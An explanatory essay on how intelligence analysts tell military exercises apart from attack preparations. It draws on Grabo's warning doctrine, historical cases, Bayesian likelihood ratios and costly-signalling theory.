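# Indicators that separate military exercises from preparations for attack

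## How exercises and attack preparations resemble each other

Military warning is the branch of intelligence work that tries to establish whether a foreign state is preparing to attack. Most of its evidence concerns where the other side's troops, aircraft and ships are, what they have with them, and what has changed since last month. Armies move for several reasons, but their movements look much the same from outside. Both exercises and preparations for war bring tanks, artillery and headquarters into border regions in peacetime.

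Suppose a satellite photographs an armoured division of perhaps ten thousand soldiers in a forest near a border, far from its usual garrison. The photograph fits four explanations. The division may be on exercise and due to go home in two weeks. It may be part of a coercive buildup, in which a government deploys forces to win concessions by threat but hasn't decided to attack. The government may have sent it to defend against a feared attack from across the border. Or the division may be waiting for the order to invade.

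The purpose of a deployment can also change. A government that deploys troops as a threat may use them if the threat fails, and one that plans to attack may stop if the other side gives way. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook on warning, Cynthia Grabo (2002) uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. The United States never attacked the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but only because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. In her view, it would be wrong to conclude from this that an attack had been unlikely.

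She also describes how a group of analysts typically handles such a case. Nearly everyone agrees that heavy activity on the border of "Country X" deserves watching. Fewer agree on whether it is a real mobilisation or an exercise. They agree least on whether X intends to attack its neighbour or is only putting pressure on it, running an unusually realistic war game or keeping its options open. This is the question the government most needs answered. A committee that cannot settle it tends to report that the situation "remains very tense", which is indisputable but too vague to be useful.

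### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Grabo and the offices where she worked. US Army Intelligence recruited her from the University of Chicago shortly after Pearl Harbor, and she specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired three decades later. North Korea's attack on South Korea in June 1950 caught the American agencies largely by surprise. Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* recounts that within weeks they had an interagency group, soon called the Watch Committee, meeting every week to look for signs of the next attack. The committee lasted until 1975, and she was a senior researcher and writer for it throughout. Its supporting staff, the National Indications Center, had only nine analysts, a director and a deputy, according to Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a talk that Euan Davis, the centre's director, gave to military planners in April 1972.

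That same year the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing her textbook, *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), as a secret document. *Anticipating Surprise* is the condensed public version. Her cases come mostly from the Second World War and the Cold War. She also took part in many of the disputes she describes, nearly always on the side of those who wanted to issue a warning, which may have influenced her account of who was right.

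An *indicator* is an event that analysts list in advance as something an opponent would probably do before attacking, such as calling up reservists. An *indication* is an observation suggesting that a listed event is happening, such as a traveller's report that the men of one town received their call-up papers on Tuesday. For Grabo, almost anything can be an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note, a rumour or the absence of something normal. Outsiders often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters because a listed event can happen without anybody noticing, and a report of one can be false.

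An *indicator list* collects such events for a particular opponent or region. American agencies began compiling lists in about 1948, with the Soviet Union in mind, and in the 1950s added special ones for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait. The compilers reasoned that any attacker must supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and issue an order. They added detail from the opponent's military doctrine. Their best source was the opponent's conduct in a recent crisis, and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 led to a number of refinements.

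For a time the lists also sorted events into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but this proved unreliable. One Soviet regiment near Czechoslovakia reportedly received its basic load, the standard quantity of ammunition a unit carries into combat, on 9 May 1968. Under that scheme, this would have meant an attack within days, but the invasion came more than three months later. Grabo has modest expectations of the lists in any case, because even a great crisis may produce only a small fraction of the events on a long list, and the best collection system will observe only some of those.

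The *order of battle* is the list of an opponent's units with their strength, equipment and location. A typical entry would include a tank division's number, its garrison town, and how many tanks and men it has.

A *discriminating indicator* is one much more likely to appear before an attack than during an exercise or a bluff. The arrival of a division near a border is a poor one, since all four explanations predict it. The formation of wartime commands is much better. Grabo lists it among the steps that "do not occur for exercises", together with full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to a commander's authority. Her test is to ask how often a given step has occurred in peacetime, including during crises that did not lead to war. The likelihood ratio, introduced later, expresses this test as a number. However, a state that expects to be invaded may also mobilise fully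 and set up its wartime commands, and Grabo grants that major preparations may be defensive. Such steps are therefore much better at distinguishing real war preparations from an exercise than at showing whether a state plans to attack or defend itself.

### Reasoning back to the decision

An attack begins with a decision, which staffs turn into a plan that units carry out. Analysts can learn of the decision directly only through a well-placed spy or a hidden microphone, and plans are nearly as well guarded. So they mostly try to infer what the leadership has decided from fragments of the plan's execution, such as a train carrying tanks, a closed road, or a general who has left the capital.

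"Actions flow from decisions, not decisions from actions," Grabo writes, admitting that this sounds like a truism. She was responding to analysts who habitually reported that a deployment increased the enemy's capability to attack "if he should decide to do so". The phrase places the decision in the future, although someone must already have decided something for the troops to be deployed. It also reassures readers that there is plenty of time.

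Her remedy is a chronology that lists every odd event by the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. If a shift in propaganda and a secret call-up of reservists began at the same time, some earlier decision probably led to both. The same reports could look unconnected if they were sorted by date of arrival.

However, a moving division proves only that somebody decided to move it. Exercises and deployments meant merely to frighten also begin with a decision and a plan. Grabo concedes that leaders decide in stages, order some preparations as a contingency, and sometimes move forces for pressure with no intention of going further. Her principle shows that leaders have decided something, but not whether they have decided to attack.

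Analysts may also have very few fragments of evidence to work with. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, with tanks and the equipment of whole missile units, and not even a rumour of their movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West. Almost everything American analysts knew came from observing the high seas and Cuba itself.

### Why an exercise makes good cover

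A government that cannot hide a military buildup can give a false reason for it. Grabo calls this *cover* and notes that throughout history the usual cover has been that the troops are "on maneuvers". A *cover exercise* is a drill, real or only announced, that a government uses to explain away the movement of forces for an attack.

An exercise is an effective cover story for attack preparations because much of the story can be true. It justifies moving troops, fuel and headquarters to places where they would otherwise attract questions. It also trains soldiers for the attack, since a drill can rehearse parts of the actual war plan. And the government can announce the exercise openly, which is far easier than keeping large columns secret.

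In July and August 1968 the Soviet Union announced a series of exercises in its western regions and in Eastern Europe. Grabo concludes that no genuine exercise took place and that all the activity was preparation for invading Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts nevertheless passed on the announcements more or less at face value. Davis and Grabo rate the Soviet deception as elementary and attribute its success mostly to the analysts' habit of trusting such announcements. For years, whenever Moscow had announced a major exercise of the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance, an exercise of some kind had followed at the stated time and place. The habit was so strong that some reviews written after the invasion still described the scenarios of the supposed exercises, using information taken entirely from the Soviet press.

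Analysts can mistake attack preparations for exercises even when the enemy does little to deceive them. In *Strategic Warning*, an article on the timing of attacks, Grabo recalls that American intelligence detected some of North Korea's final preparations in June 1950 but interpreted them as exercises. Nobody in authority expected an invasion. For at least a year, about one report a month had predicted an attack on a specific date, and each date had passed quietly. Grabo observes that people tend to dismiss even a partial mobilisation as a drill when politics are calm, but would find it alarming in a crisis.

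Indicators can separate exercises from attack preparations only because the resemblance is incomplete. Exercises rehearse a war plan in pieces and often on a small scale, sometimes with staffs and no troops. A state almost never rehearses the whole plan at full scale, because doing so is expensive and disrupts ordinary life. In 1968 the Soviet Union took trucks and their drivers out of the civilian economy at the height of the harvest, which an army has little reason to do for a normal summer exercise.

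### What shows early and what stays hidden

The largest and most visible preparations for an attack, moving whole formations and stockpiling behind them, often begin weeks or months ahead. Once they are complete, the attacker can strike more or less when it chooses. Grabo thinks the many people who assume that the evidence improves as an attack approaches therefore have the order of events wrong. American doctrine once made the same assumption. A 1966 national estimate held that intelligence would probably give no warning of a Soviet intent to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

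The remaining preparations are small and quiet. Commanders confer and carry out inspections, and units draw their basic loads of ammunition. Troops move to their starting positions at night and keep off the radio. The attack order may go out only hours beforehand. Detecting any of this in time takes an agent inside the right headquarters with a fast way to report, or the luck of a defector. So an observer may see a burst of movement, then a lull, and relax while these last preparations continue.

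Around 1 August 1968, American intelligence judged the Soviet forces around Czechoslovakia highly ready to invade. No invasion followed, Moscow and Prague reached a shaky political agreement, and assessments began to emphasize the danger less, although supplies were still flowing forward. The troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August. Similarly, Japanese officers in 1945 followed the Soviet buildup against their army in Manchuria for months and correctly concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. They still had no immediate warning when it came, at about midnight on 8 August.

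Dates are also easy to change. Of 162 planned attacks in a study by Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early. Grabo concludes that analysts should judge whether an attack is probable and be very wary of saying when.

The issue of ammunition and the order to advance would distinguish an attack from an exercise far better than the deployment of another division, but they are the hardest things to observe. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, concludes from Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 that military plans are dangerous if they depend on receiving an unmistakable sign. Grabo holds that some indicators are unambiguous in themselves. This is compatible with the article's conclusion, because a government may fail to see even an unambiguous indicator.

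### Counting units or reading a sample

Grabo describes two kinds of analyst who disagree about how far to go beyond incomplete evidence. The order-of-battle analyst counts only confirmed units. Before moving a division on the map, he wants to know which division it is and whether it has really left its garrison. The indications analyst treats what he can see as a sample. If one unit in the area has drawn its ammunition, he reasons that others probably have too, and that whatever he can prove is likely to be the minimum.

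The indications analysts and order-of-battle analysts clashed most sharply in the summer of 1950, during the Korean War. Reports described large numbers of Chinese troops travelling north, and some described trains running day and night. The indications analysts wanted to warn of a major buildup in Manchuria, which borders Korea. The order-of-battle analysts replied that they had too little evidence to place any particular unit there. They did not let the committee's reports mention any elements of the Chinese Fourth Field Army in Manchuria until the end of August, and they did not accept that parts of six armies had arrived until around 1 October. Grabo estimates that their criteria delayed warning by at least six weeks. In late November, the Chinese launched a massive offensive against the American and allied forces in Korea.

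She also notes that order-of-battle specialists took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had entered South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. In early August 1968, some eleven or twelve Soviet divisions were in Poland, where two were normal. Even the indications analysts, whom their colleagues thought alarmist, would hardly have believed the number was so high.

There are still reasons to use the cautious method. In peacetime an error in the order of battle does little harm, and a list that includes every rumour soon becomes worthless. Guessing beyond the evidence can also exaggerate a threat, as American estimates of Soviet missile strength did in the late 1950s. In most of Grabo's examples, the troops had moved. She does not count the times when an analyst extrapolated from a few sightings and the rest of the army turned out to be in barracks, so the bolder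 method's error rate is unknown.

She proposes that order-of-battle analysts keep their standards but lose their veto in a crisis, and that a superior hear both sides. This would have brought the Manchurian buildup to the government's attention sooner, but it would not have established the buildup's purpose. In the week before American and allied forces first met Chinese troops in Korea, in October 1950, the warning committee itself reported a growing probability that China had decided against open intervention.

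## How much an indicator should change the estimate

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if one is not. It quantifies Grabo's test of how often a step occurs in peacetime. If an army issues winter clothing before 90 per cent of its winter attacks and in 90 per cent of its winter exercises, the ratio is 1, and a report of winter clothing should not change the estimate. A ratio above 1 should raise the estimated probability of an attack, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

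The new estimate also depends on how probable an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines that earlier probability with the evidence from the indicator. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 2 per cent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

*odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

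### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that one large exercise in fifty hides preparations for an attack, a base rate of 2 per cent. The army moves stocks of blood forward before 80 per cent of its attacks but in only 4 per cent of its other exercises, since blood is scarce and soon spoils. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. An analyst who learns that blood stocks have moved near the border multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 20 and gets 20 to 49, a probability of about 29 per cent.

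Counting cases shows why the chance of an attack is only 29 per cent when blood supplies appear. Out of 1,000 exercises, 20 cover an attack, and blood supplies appear in 16 of those. They also appear in about 39 of the 980 harmless exercises. An attack therefore follows in 16 of the roughly 55 cases where blood supplies appear. Blood supplies precede 80 per cent of attacks, but that is not the chance of an attack once they appear. A government might still sensibly put its troops on alert at 29 per cent.

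The absence of forward stocks of blood lowers the probability of an attack from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, because such stocks are absent before 20 per cent of attacks and in 96 per cent of harmless exercises, a ratio of about 0.21. This assumes that the analyst would have seen any stocks that were there. If half of all forward stocks escape notice, the lack of a report lowers the probability only to about 1.2 per cent.

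Analysts easily overlook the absence of expected activity, because reports describe things that happened. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of CIA forecasting in the 1970s, describes a partial remedy. When it seemed necessary, the organisers added an item on how likely it was that "only these events would occur (and be seen)" under each hypothesis.

### When a second indicator adds nothing

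Suppose the army also cancels all leave, as it does before half of its attacks and during a tenth of its other exercises. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 100 to 49 and the probability rises to about 67 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two indicators are independent among attacks and among exercises. In each group, cancelled leave must be as common when blood has been delivered as when it hasn't. Suppose the second report is instead about the refrigerated lorries that delivered the blood. Blood always arrives in such lorries, so the report adds no information and the probability stays at 29 per cent.

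Dependence can also be harder to spot, when one indicator does not cause the other. The few exercises that use real blood supplies may be the army's most realistic ones, and perhaps half of those also cancel leave. Once the analyst knows about the blood, cancelled leave is as likely in an exercise as before an attack, so its ratio falls from 5 down to 1.

In *A Theorem for Prediction*, a 1967 article, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick proposed a working rule that analysts should combine items so closely associated that judging them separately would count the same thing twice. A series of photographs of one missile site under construction counts as one piece of evidence, and so do ten broadcasts on one propaganda theme. Analysts can use the rule to deal with obvious repetition, but they could discover the link between blood supplies and cancelled leave only by knowing how the army runs its exercises.

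### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

Intelligence analysts call the power of evidence to separate hypotheses its *diagnosticity*. Many know the idea from Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999), but the agency was using it earlier. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, presented in 1970, calls evidence diagnostic when it is more likely under some hypotheses than others. A high fever shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor distinguish influenza from malaria. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well does not help an analyst choose among them, however alarming it is.

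The value of an indicator depends on which hypotheses the analyst is comparing. The worked example included only two, an attack and a harmless exercise. The table adds a third, a coercive buildup, again with invented figures. A government that wants its threat to look serious may well send blood supplies forward, and in the table it does so 60 per cent of the time.

| | Attack | Coercive buildup | Exercise |
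|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in 1,000 deployments | 20 | 80 | 900 |
| Share with forward blood | 80% | 60% | 4% |
| Cases with forward blood | 16 | 48 | 36 |

Blood supplies now appear in 100 deployments, 16 of which end in attack, so they raise the probability of attack from 2 to 16 per cent, instead of to 29 per cent as before. The probability of coercion rises the most, from 8 to 48 per cent. Blood supplies still distinguish an attack from an exercise very well, with a ratio of 20, but the ratio between an attack and a coercive buildup is only 80 to 60, or about 1.3.

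Zlotnick describes a crisis in which a large power threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Its earlier warnings, propaganda and military alerts have already convinced analysts that it will at least apply strong pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely under strong pressure as before an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. After the invasion, people wonder how anyone could have missed what the troop movements meant.

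The analysts in Zlotnick's case were still right to give the movements little weight, because the only open question was whether the large power would attack or only threaten to.

### Where the starting odds come from

The probability of attack also depends heavily on the base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a base rate of one in 500 gives a probability of about 4 per cent, and a base rate of one in ten gives about 69 per cent. Analysts who agree on how strongly blood supplies moved forward indicate an attack can therefore still disagree about whether to alert the president.

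A historical count of how often exercises have ended in attacks would help by providing a base rate. Whaley's 162 cases cannot supply it, because all of them were planned attacks and a base rate must also include exercises that no attack followed. Historians have written far less about those. Someone would also have to decide which exercises to count. A routine autumn drill probably carries a very different risk from a sudden one held during a border dispute, but the more closely the cases have to resemble the present one, the fewer there are to count.

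None of the CIA trials described below started from such a count. Schweitzer notes that political events have no objective probabilities, and that earlier examples are often ambiguous or don't apply. By contrast, he says, the method worked well for identifying military units in photographs. An analyst might assume that a group of ten tanks appears in 90 per cent of motorised rifle battalions and 10 per cent of infantry units. Analysts began with guesses like these and later supplemented them by studying units whose identity they knew. They had many battalions to study, whereas wars are rare.

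### The CIA's trials

The agency became interested in Bayes' rule partly because of laboratory work at the University of Michigan, which Zlotnick's 1967 article describes. Students read a scenario of international events and judged how much more likely each event would be under various war hypotheses than under peace. They also estimated the overall odds. When their judgments of the events implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically said 2 to 1. When the judgments implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they said about 6 to 1. Their judgments of the events thus justified much more confidence than they expressed. Perhaps intelligence analysts did the same, in which case a warning office could improve its estimates by asking them only about single items and using Bayes' rule to calculate the overall odds.

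In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tried this on the Cuban missile crisis, using the evidence available in 1962. The staff put the January 1962 odds at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union soon shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Moscow had never sent such missiles to a foreign country, and aerial photography had not confirmed any of more than 200 reports of missiles on the island. The staff then gave each item of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1. They raised the ratio to the power of the rating, so doubtful reports counted for less. For example, a Cuban official had reportedly boasted that Cuba would become "the buckle" in a belt of bases. The staff judged this boast 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not. They rated its reliability at 0.5, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

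By mid-September the odds had fallen to 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. American aircraft photographed the missiles about a week later. The result is encouraging, but the people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome, and such knowledge is hard to set aside. Zlotnick also found that combining related reports left few separate items, so the starting odds strongly influenced the answer. He suggested repeating the calculation with different figures to see whether the conclusion held.

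A second replay, in 1968, dealt with China's entry into the Korean War. According to *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020), a blog article about the partly declassified report, the replay started on 15 September 1950 with a 10 per cent probability that more than 100,000 Chinese troops would join the fighting. The probability rose to 75 per cent by mid-November. By then American and allied forces had met Chinese troops in Korea, which presumably accounts for some of the rise.

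The next trial took place before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight could not affect it. In August 1969, after months of tension between the Soviet Union and China, several intelligence officers warned that Moscow would probably launch a major attack within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts from six CIA offices followed the question through September. On 30 August their estimates of the probability of an attack ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

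Each week the analysts gave an intuitive estimate of the probability of an attack. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the Soviet Union not calling up reservists, and the organisers merged these into one list without duplicates. Each analyst then judged how likely it was that each event had occurred, how probable it would be if an attack were coming, and how probable it would be if not. A modified form of Bayes' rule turned these judgements into a second estimate. The calculated probability was always lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85 per cent.

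No attack came, so the calculation's lower figures were more accurate for five of the six analysts. They would have been less accurate had the Soviet Union attacked, and Fisk points out that no theorem guarantees better warnings from repeated use of the rule. The five successes are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because all six analysts were forecasting the same event and any method that produced low numbers that September would have looked good.

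Fisk was more confident that the trial had improved the analysts' arguments. Before it began, they accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because the analysts hadn't recorded which facts they had considered. Afterwards an official could see, for instance, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking was irrelevant while another took it as strong evidence against war, though the official still had to decide who was right.

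The agency later used the method in regular reports. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, recalls that this was his methods staff's first major project and that CIA director William Colby had suggested it. Between 1974 and 1976, panels of analysts assessed the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive and of wars between the Soviet Union and China and between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

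The Middle East series Schweitzer describes had four hypotheses, each covering the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack, an Israeli attack, or an Egyptian renunciation of the disengagement agreement with Israel. The analysts generally began by giving no major hostilities a probability of 70 to 95 per cent. They submitted items of evidence, received the combined list without the contributors' names, and rated each item alone. Most items moved the estimate only slightly. In one simplified example, Israel's finance minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks this statement is 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack on Syria and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, so the probability of attack rises from 10 to 12 per cent.

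No hostilities broke out during the live trials. Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, but concedes that the method's predictive value would be hard to judge until a war broke out during a trial. A forecaster who predicted "no war" every month would have had the same record. The live trials therefore show that the method can avoid false alarms. Evidence that it can also warn of an attack comes from the replays, whose organisers already knew that an attack had followed.

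The participants also found practical problems. Evidence becomes outdated as governments change their minds, so Schweitzer's group periodically dropped old items and recalculated from the starting estimates. The reports were at least three days old when readers received them, which made the procedure too slow for a crisis. A few analysts adjusted their ratings to get the answer they wanted, but this largely stopped once the charts no longer identified them.

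The method also has difficulty with events that influence a decision without revealing it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against placing missiles in Cuba. Such a warning is more likely if missiles are coming, so applying the rule mechanically would raise the odds that they were, yet Kennedy hoped the warning would stop the shipment. For such events, Zlotnick advised analysts to imagine even odds and judge directly how the event would change them. He admitted that this gave up one of the method's main attractions, since the analyst was again judging the hypothesis itself.

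The broadest objection was that the ratios are just opinions expressed as numbers. Zlotnick agreed that they are only a rough guide to how an analyst weighs the evidence, but replied that analysts who use words disagree just as much, only less visibly. Heuer writes that country specialists typically responded to his staff's proposals with anything from scepticism to hostility, although most later thought the work was worth doing. He still expected the narrative essay to remain the main form of intelligence estimate.

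Their customers did not insist on numbers either. In *If the Weatherman Can*, a history of attempts to put numbers on intelligence judgments, Marchio (2014) cites a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence. They seemed satisfied with words such as "probably", and none mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. The officials who had pushed for numbers were also leaving. In the 2026 book *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio writes that many of the decade's analytic innovations disappeared, and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq War.

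### Disbelief and the Korean surprise of June 1950

Grabo argues that physical evidence of preparations will not persuade someone who thinks an attack inconceivable. Such a person will find another explanation for the troops and trains, and can usually attribute them to an exercise. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because someone who considers an attack impossible starts with odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Schweitzer's group had a similar problem with single items, because rating one item at zero could permanently rule out a hypothesis. He recommended entering a very small number instead.

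Taken literally, the argument applies only to someone who gives an attack no chance at all. Someone who gives it one chance in a million should reach about 14 per cent after seeing four independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. But disbelief also affects how people judge the indicators. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles near Havana. An analyst who was sure that Moscow would do nothing so foolish would also doubt the refugees. His disbelief would then count twice, in the starting odds and in his distrust of the refugees.

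Grabo's main example is June 1950, when American intelligence mistook some of North Korea's final preparations for exercises. She concludes that analysts can interpret late tactical evidence correctly only if they already have a correct judgment of how likely an attack is. The monthly reports predicting an invasion could not provide that judgment, because a warning that arrives every month whether or not an attack is coming has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Grabo agrees that analysts had no reason to give the June report more weight than the earlier ones. She suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted most or all of the reports.

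However, Grabo also blames much of the failure on poor collection. According to the CIA (2001), Charles Willoughby, General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, claimed that his liaison office had sixteen agents in North Korea, but the office's staff in Seoul doubted the agents' loyalty and reports. Grabo says the agencies had made little effort to collect more because they did not believe an attack would come.

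Her article does not specify which preparations the Americans detected. If they were mainly troop movements, an open-minded analyst would have had little reason to change the estimate much, since an exercise would have produced them too. In that case, disbelief did most of its harm earlier, by discouraging the agencies from looking for evidence that better distinguished an attack from an exercise. This explanation fits the case better than the idea that analysts had strong physical evidence and gave it no weight.

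Grabo's accounts also differ somewhat on whether anyone foresaw the invasion. In the article, she writes that American intelligence did not expect it, "at least in its official publications". In the introduction to her later book, she recalls someone saying that analysts who used indications methods had correctly forecast the invasion, and she counts the forecast among the method's successes. Both could be true if individual analysts gave warnings that their agencies never published. But she names no analyst or report in the introduction, and so many dates had been predicted that someone was likely to be right eventually. To judge how much weight the forecast deserves, a reader would need to know how often the same analysts had predicted an attack that did not come.

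## Why costly, perishable and irreversible preparations tell more

The worked example used invented percentages, and real armies fight too few wars for anyone to count the true ones. Analysts who give an indicator a high likelihood ratio therefore usually rely on an argument about why an army would bother with the preparation at all. The argument has four steps:

1. States avoid waste, so they seldom pay for a preparation that is worth less to them than it costs.
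2. Some preparations are worth their price only if fighting follows.
3. Observers can see these preparations.
4. Seeing one therefore raises the probability of an attack.

The argument works much less well against frightened defenders, who also expect to fight.

### The three properties

*Cost* is whatever a state gives up to make a preparation, including money, labour and disruption. A fleet of tank-carrying lorries is expensive, but it lasts for decades, and the army can sell it or send it elsewhere. Buying one is poor evidence of an attack next month, because an army at peace also has to move its tanks.

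*Perishability* is how quickly a preparation loses its value, whether or not anyone uses it. A forecast of river levels for the coming week costs almost nothing and commits the army to nothing, but it is useless a week later. Perishability matters most for timing, because a state may buy shells for a war that could come in ten years but has little reason to pay for something that spoils within a month unless it may need it by then.

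*Irreversibility* is how hard it is to restore the earlier state. Soldiers with chainsaws can cheaply clear a path for tanks through an old wood. The path stays usable for years, so the work isn't perishable, but the old trees can't be restored. A government that is still undecided has a reason to leave such steps until last.

A state that prepares and then doesn't fight loses more if its preparations are perishable or irreversible. If an army buys supplies for $10 million and sells them after the exercise for $9 million, the pretence costs it $1 million. If the supplies spoil, it loses the full $10 million.

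### A model of who pays

Suppose a field hospital near the border costs 10, in millions of dollars. A drilling army gets training from it worth 3. An attacking army values it at 40, because it will save many of the wounded. The drilling army would lose 7 by setting it up and the attacker would gain 30, so only the attacker does. If *c* is the cost, a preparation separates the two when

*value to a drilling state < c < value to an attacking state*

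An expensive preparation does not necessarily distinguish an attack from an exercise. Flying a hundred fighters to border airfields might cost 100, but if the practice is worth 120 to any air force, states will do it whether they are drilling or attacking. Printing phrasebooks in the neighbour's language might cost only 1. If they are worth 5 to an army about to cross the border and nothing to one staying at home, only the army about to cross will print them. Raising the cost can even make an indicator useless. If a hospital cost 50 and was worth less than that even to an attacker, no state would set one up.

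The political scientist James Fearon similarly argued in 1994 that mobilisation is informative only if its cost affects states with little resolve, or willingness to fight, more than states with a lot. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) quotes the passage. An act that meets this condition is a *costly signal*. It informs observers because a state that did not intend to fight would not find it worthwhile.

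Some governments have no wish to fight but want a neighbour to think they will. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that states know more about their own strength and resolve than others do, and have an incentive to misrepresent both. If being believed would win such a government concessions worth 15, and it has no other use for the hospital, it can pay 10 for the hospital and still gain 5. Any bluffer will pay if being believed is worth at least *c*. The hospital then shows that the army is not merely drilling, but it no longer separates an attack from a bluff.

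Bluffing usually weakens the evidence without making it worthless. In an example from Slantchev's *Military Threats*, the value a state puts on a disputed prize is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the state will fight only if the value is above three quarters, so the initial chance that it will fight is 25 per cent. If every state with a value above one half makes a threat, a state that makes one has a 50 per cent chance of fighting. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is 3, because all the states that would fight make the threat, but only a third of the others do.

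The other side's doubts also limit bluffing. An opponent who suspects a bluff will sometimes resist, and the risk of then having to back down or fight discourages some states from bluffing.

### Jervis on signals and indices

The driving idea of political scientist Robert Jervis's first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), was, in his words, "Why should we believe anything?" (quoted in CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*). Jervis divided the evidence that states give about themselves into signals and indices. A *signal*, such as a diplomatic note, has an agreed meaning, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An *index* is evidence that observers believe is hard to manipulate because it is tied to the fact it shows.

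*Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index may be hard to manipulate because faking it would cost too much or because it is too integral to the actor. Cost is therefore only one possible source of credibility. A tremor in an ambassador's voice costs nothing, but it can serve as an index because few people can control it.

However, an index depends on observers' beliefs about the connection, which may be wrong. A government that learns its neighbour watches for field hospitals can set one up for show. The hospital then works as a signal, even though the neighbour still treats it as an index.

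Signals that require little spending can also be informative. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can damage a state's relationship with another beyond the issue in dispute, which gives a government with little resolve a reason not to make it. An analyst should therefore not ignore an ultimatum because it requires no expensive preparations.

### Fearon on sunk costs and tied hands

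*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, and *ties hands* by creating a penalty for failing to follow through. A president who promises on television to defend an ally spends nothing at the time, but voters may punish him if he backs down. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. The idea of gaining credibility by making retreat difficult goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1950s Reiter (2025) describes in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*.

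A field hospital fits neither category well. A purely sunk cost, as Fearon defines it, does not change the relative value of fighting and giving way, but a hospital makes fighting less costly. Slantchev finds it hard to think of any purely sunk military cost, and suggests that exercises far from the potential war zone might qualify. An exercise at the border would not, since it also leaves trained troops where they could attack. In his model, mobilisation is paid for whatever happens, and it also improves the state's chance of winning. In the version published in 2005, he finds that states can bluff after all when mobilisation has both effects.

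*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost and classifies all four by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of carrying out the threat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | An exercise far from the war zone |
| Tied hands | Later | The state avoids the cost | A public promise to fight |
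| Instalment | Later | None | Upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | The state recovers some of the cost | Moving civilians away from the border |

Field hospitals belong in the last row. An army pays for one now and recovers some of the expense if it fights, because treating the wounded without one would have cost more. This kind of cost is closest to the separation model, in which only an attacker recovers the cost of a preparation.

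Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each learned about one kind of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then judged whether X would carry out its threat. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made it more credible.

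The participants thus responded to a cheap preparation when only a state that fought would get its money back, much as they should under the model. But their task was easier than an analyst's, because Quek told them what X had paid and how much it could recover. The experiment also measured what people find convincing, and a convincing threat may still be a bluff.

### Displayed and hidden preparations

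A field hospital can frighten another government into making concessions only if that government knows about it, so a government that sets one up in secret probably expects to use it. In the model, the gain from being believed falls to zero when a preparation is hidden, so a bluffer has no reason to pay for it.

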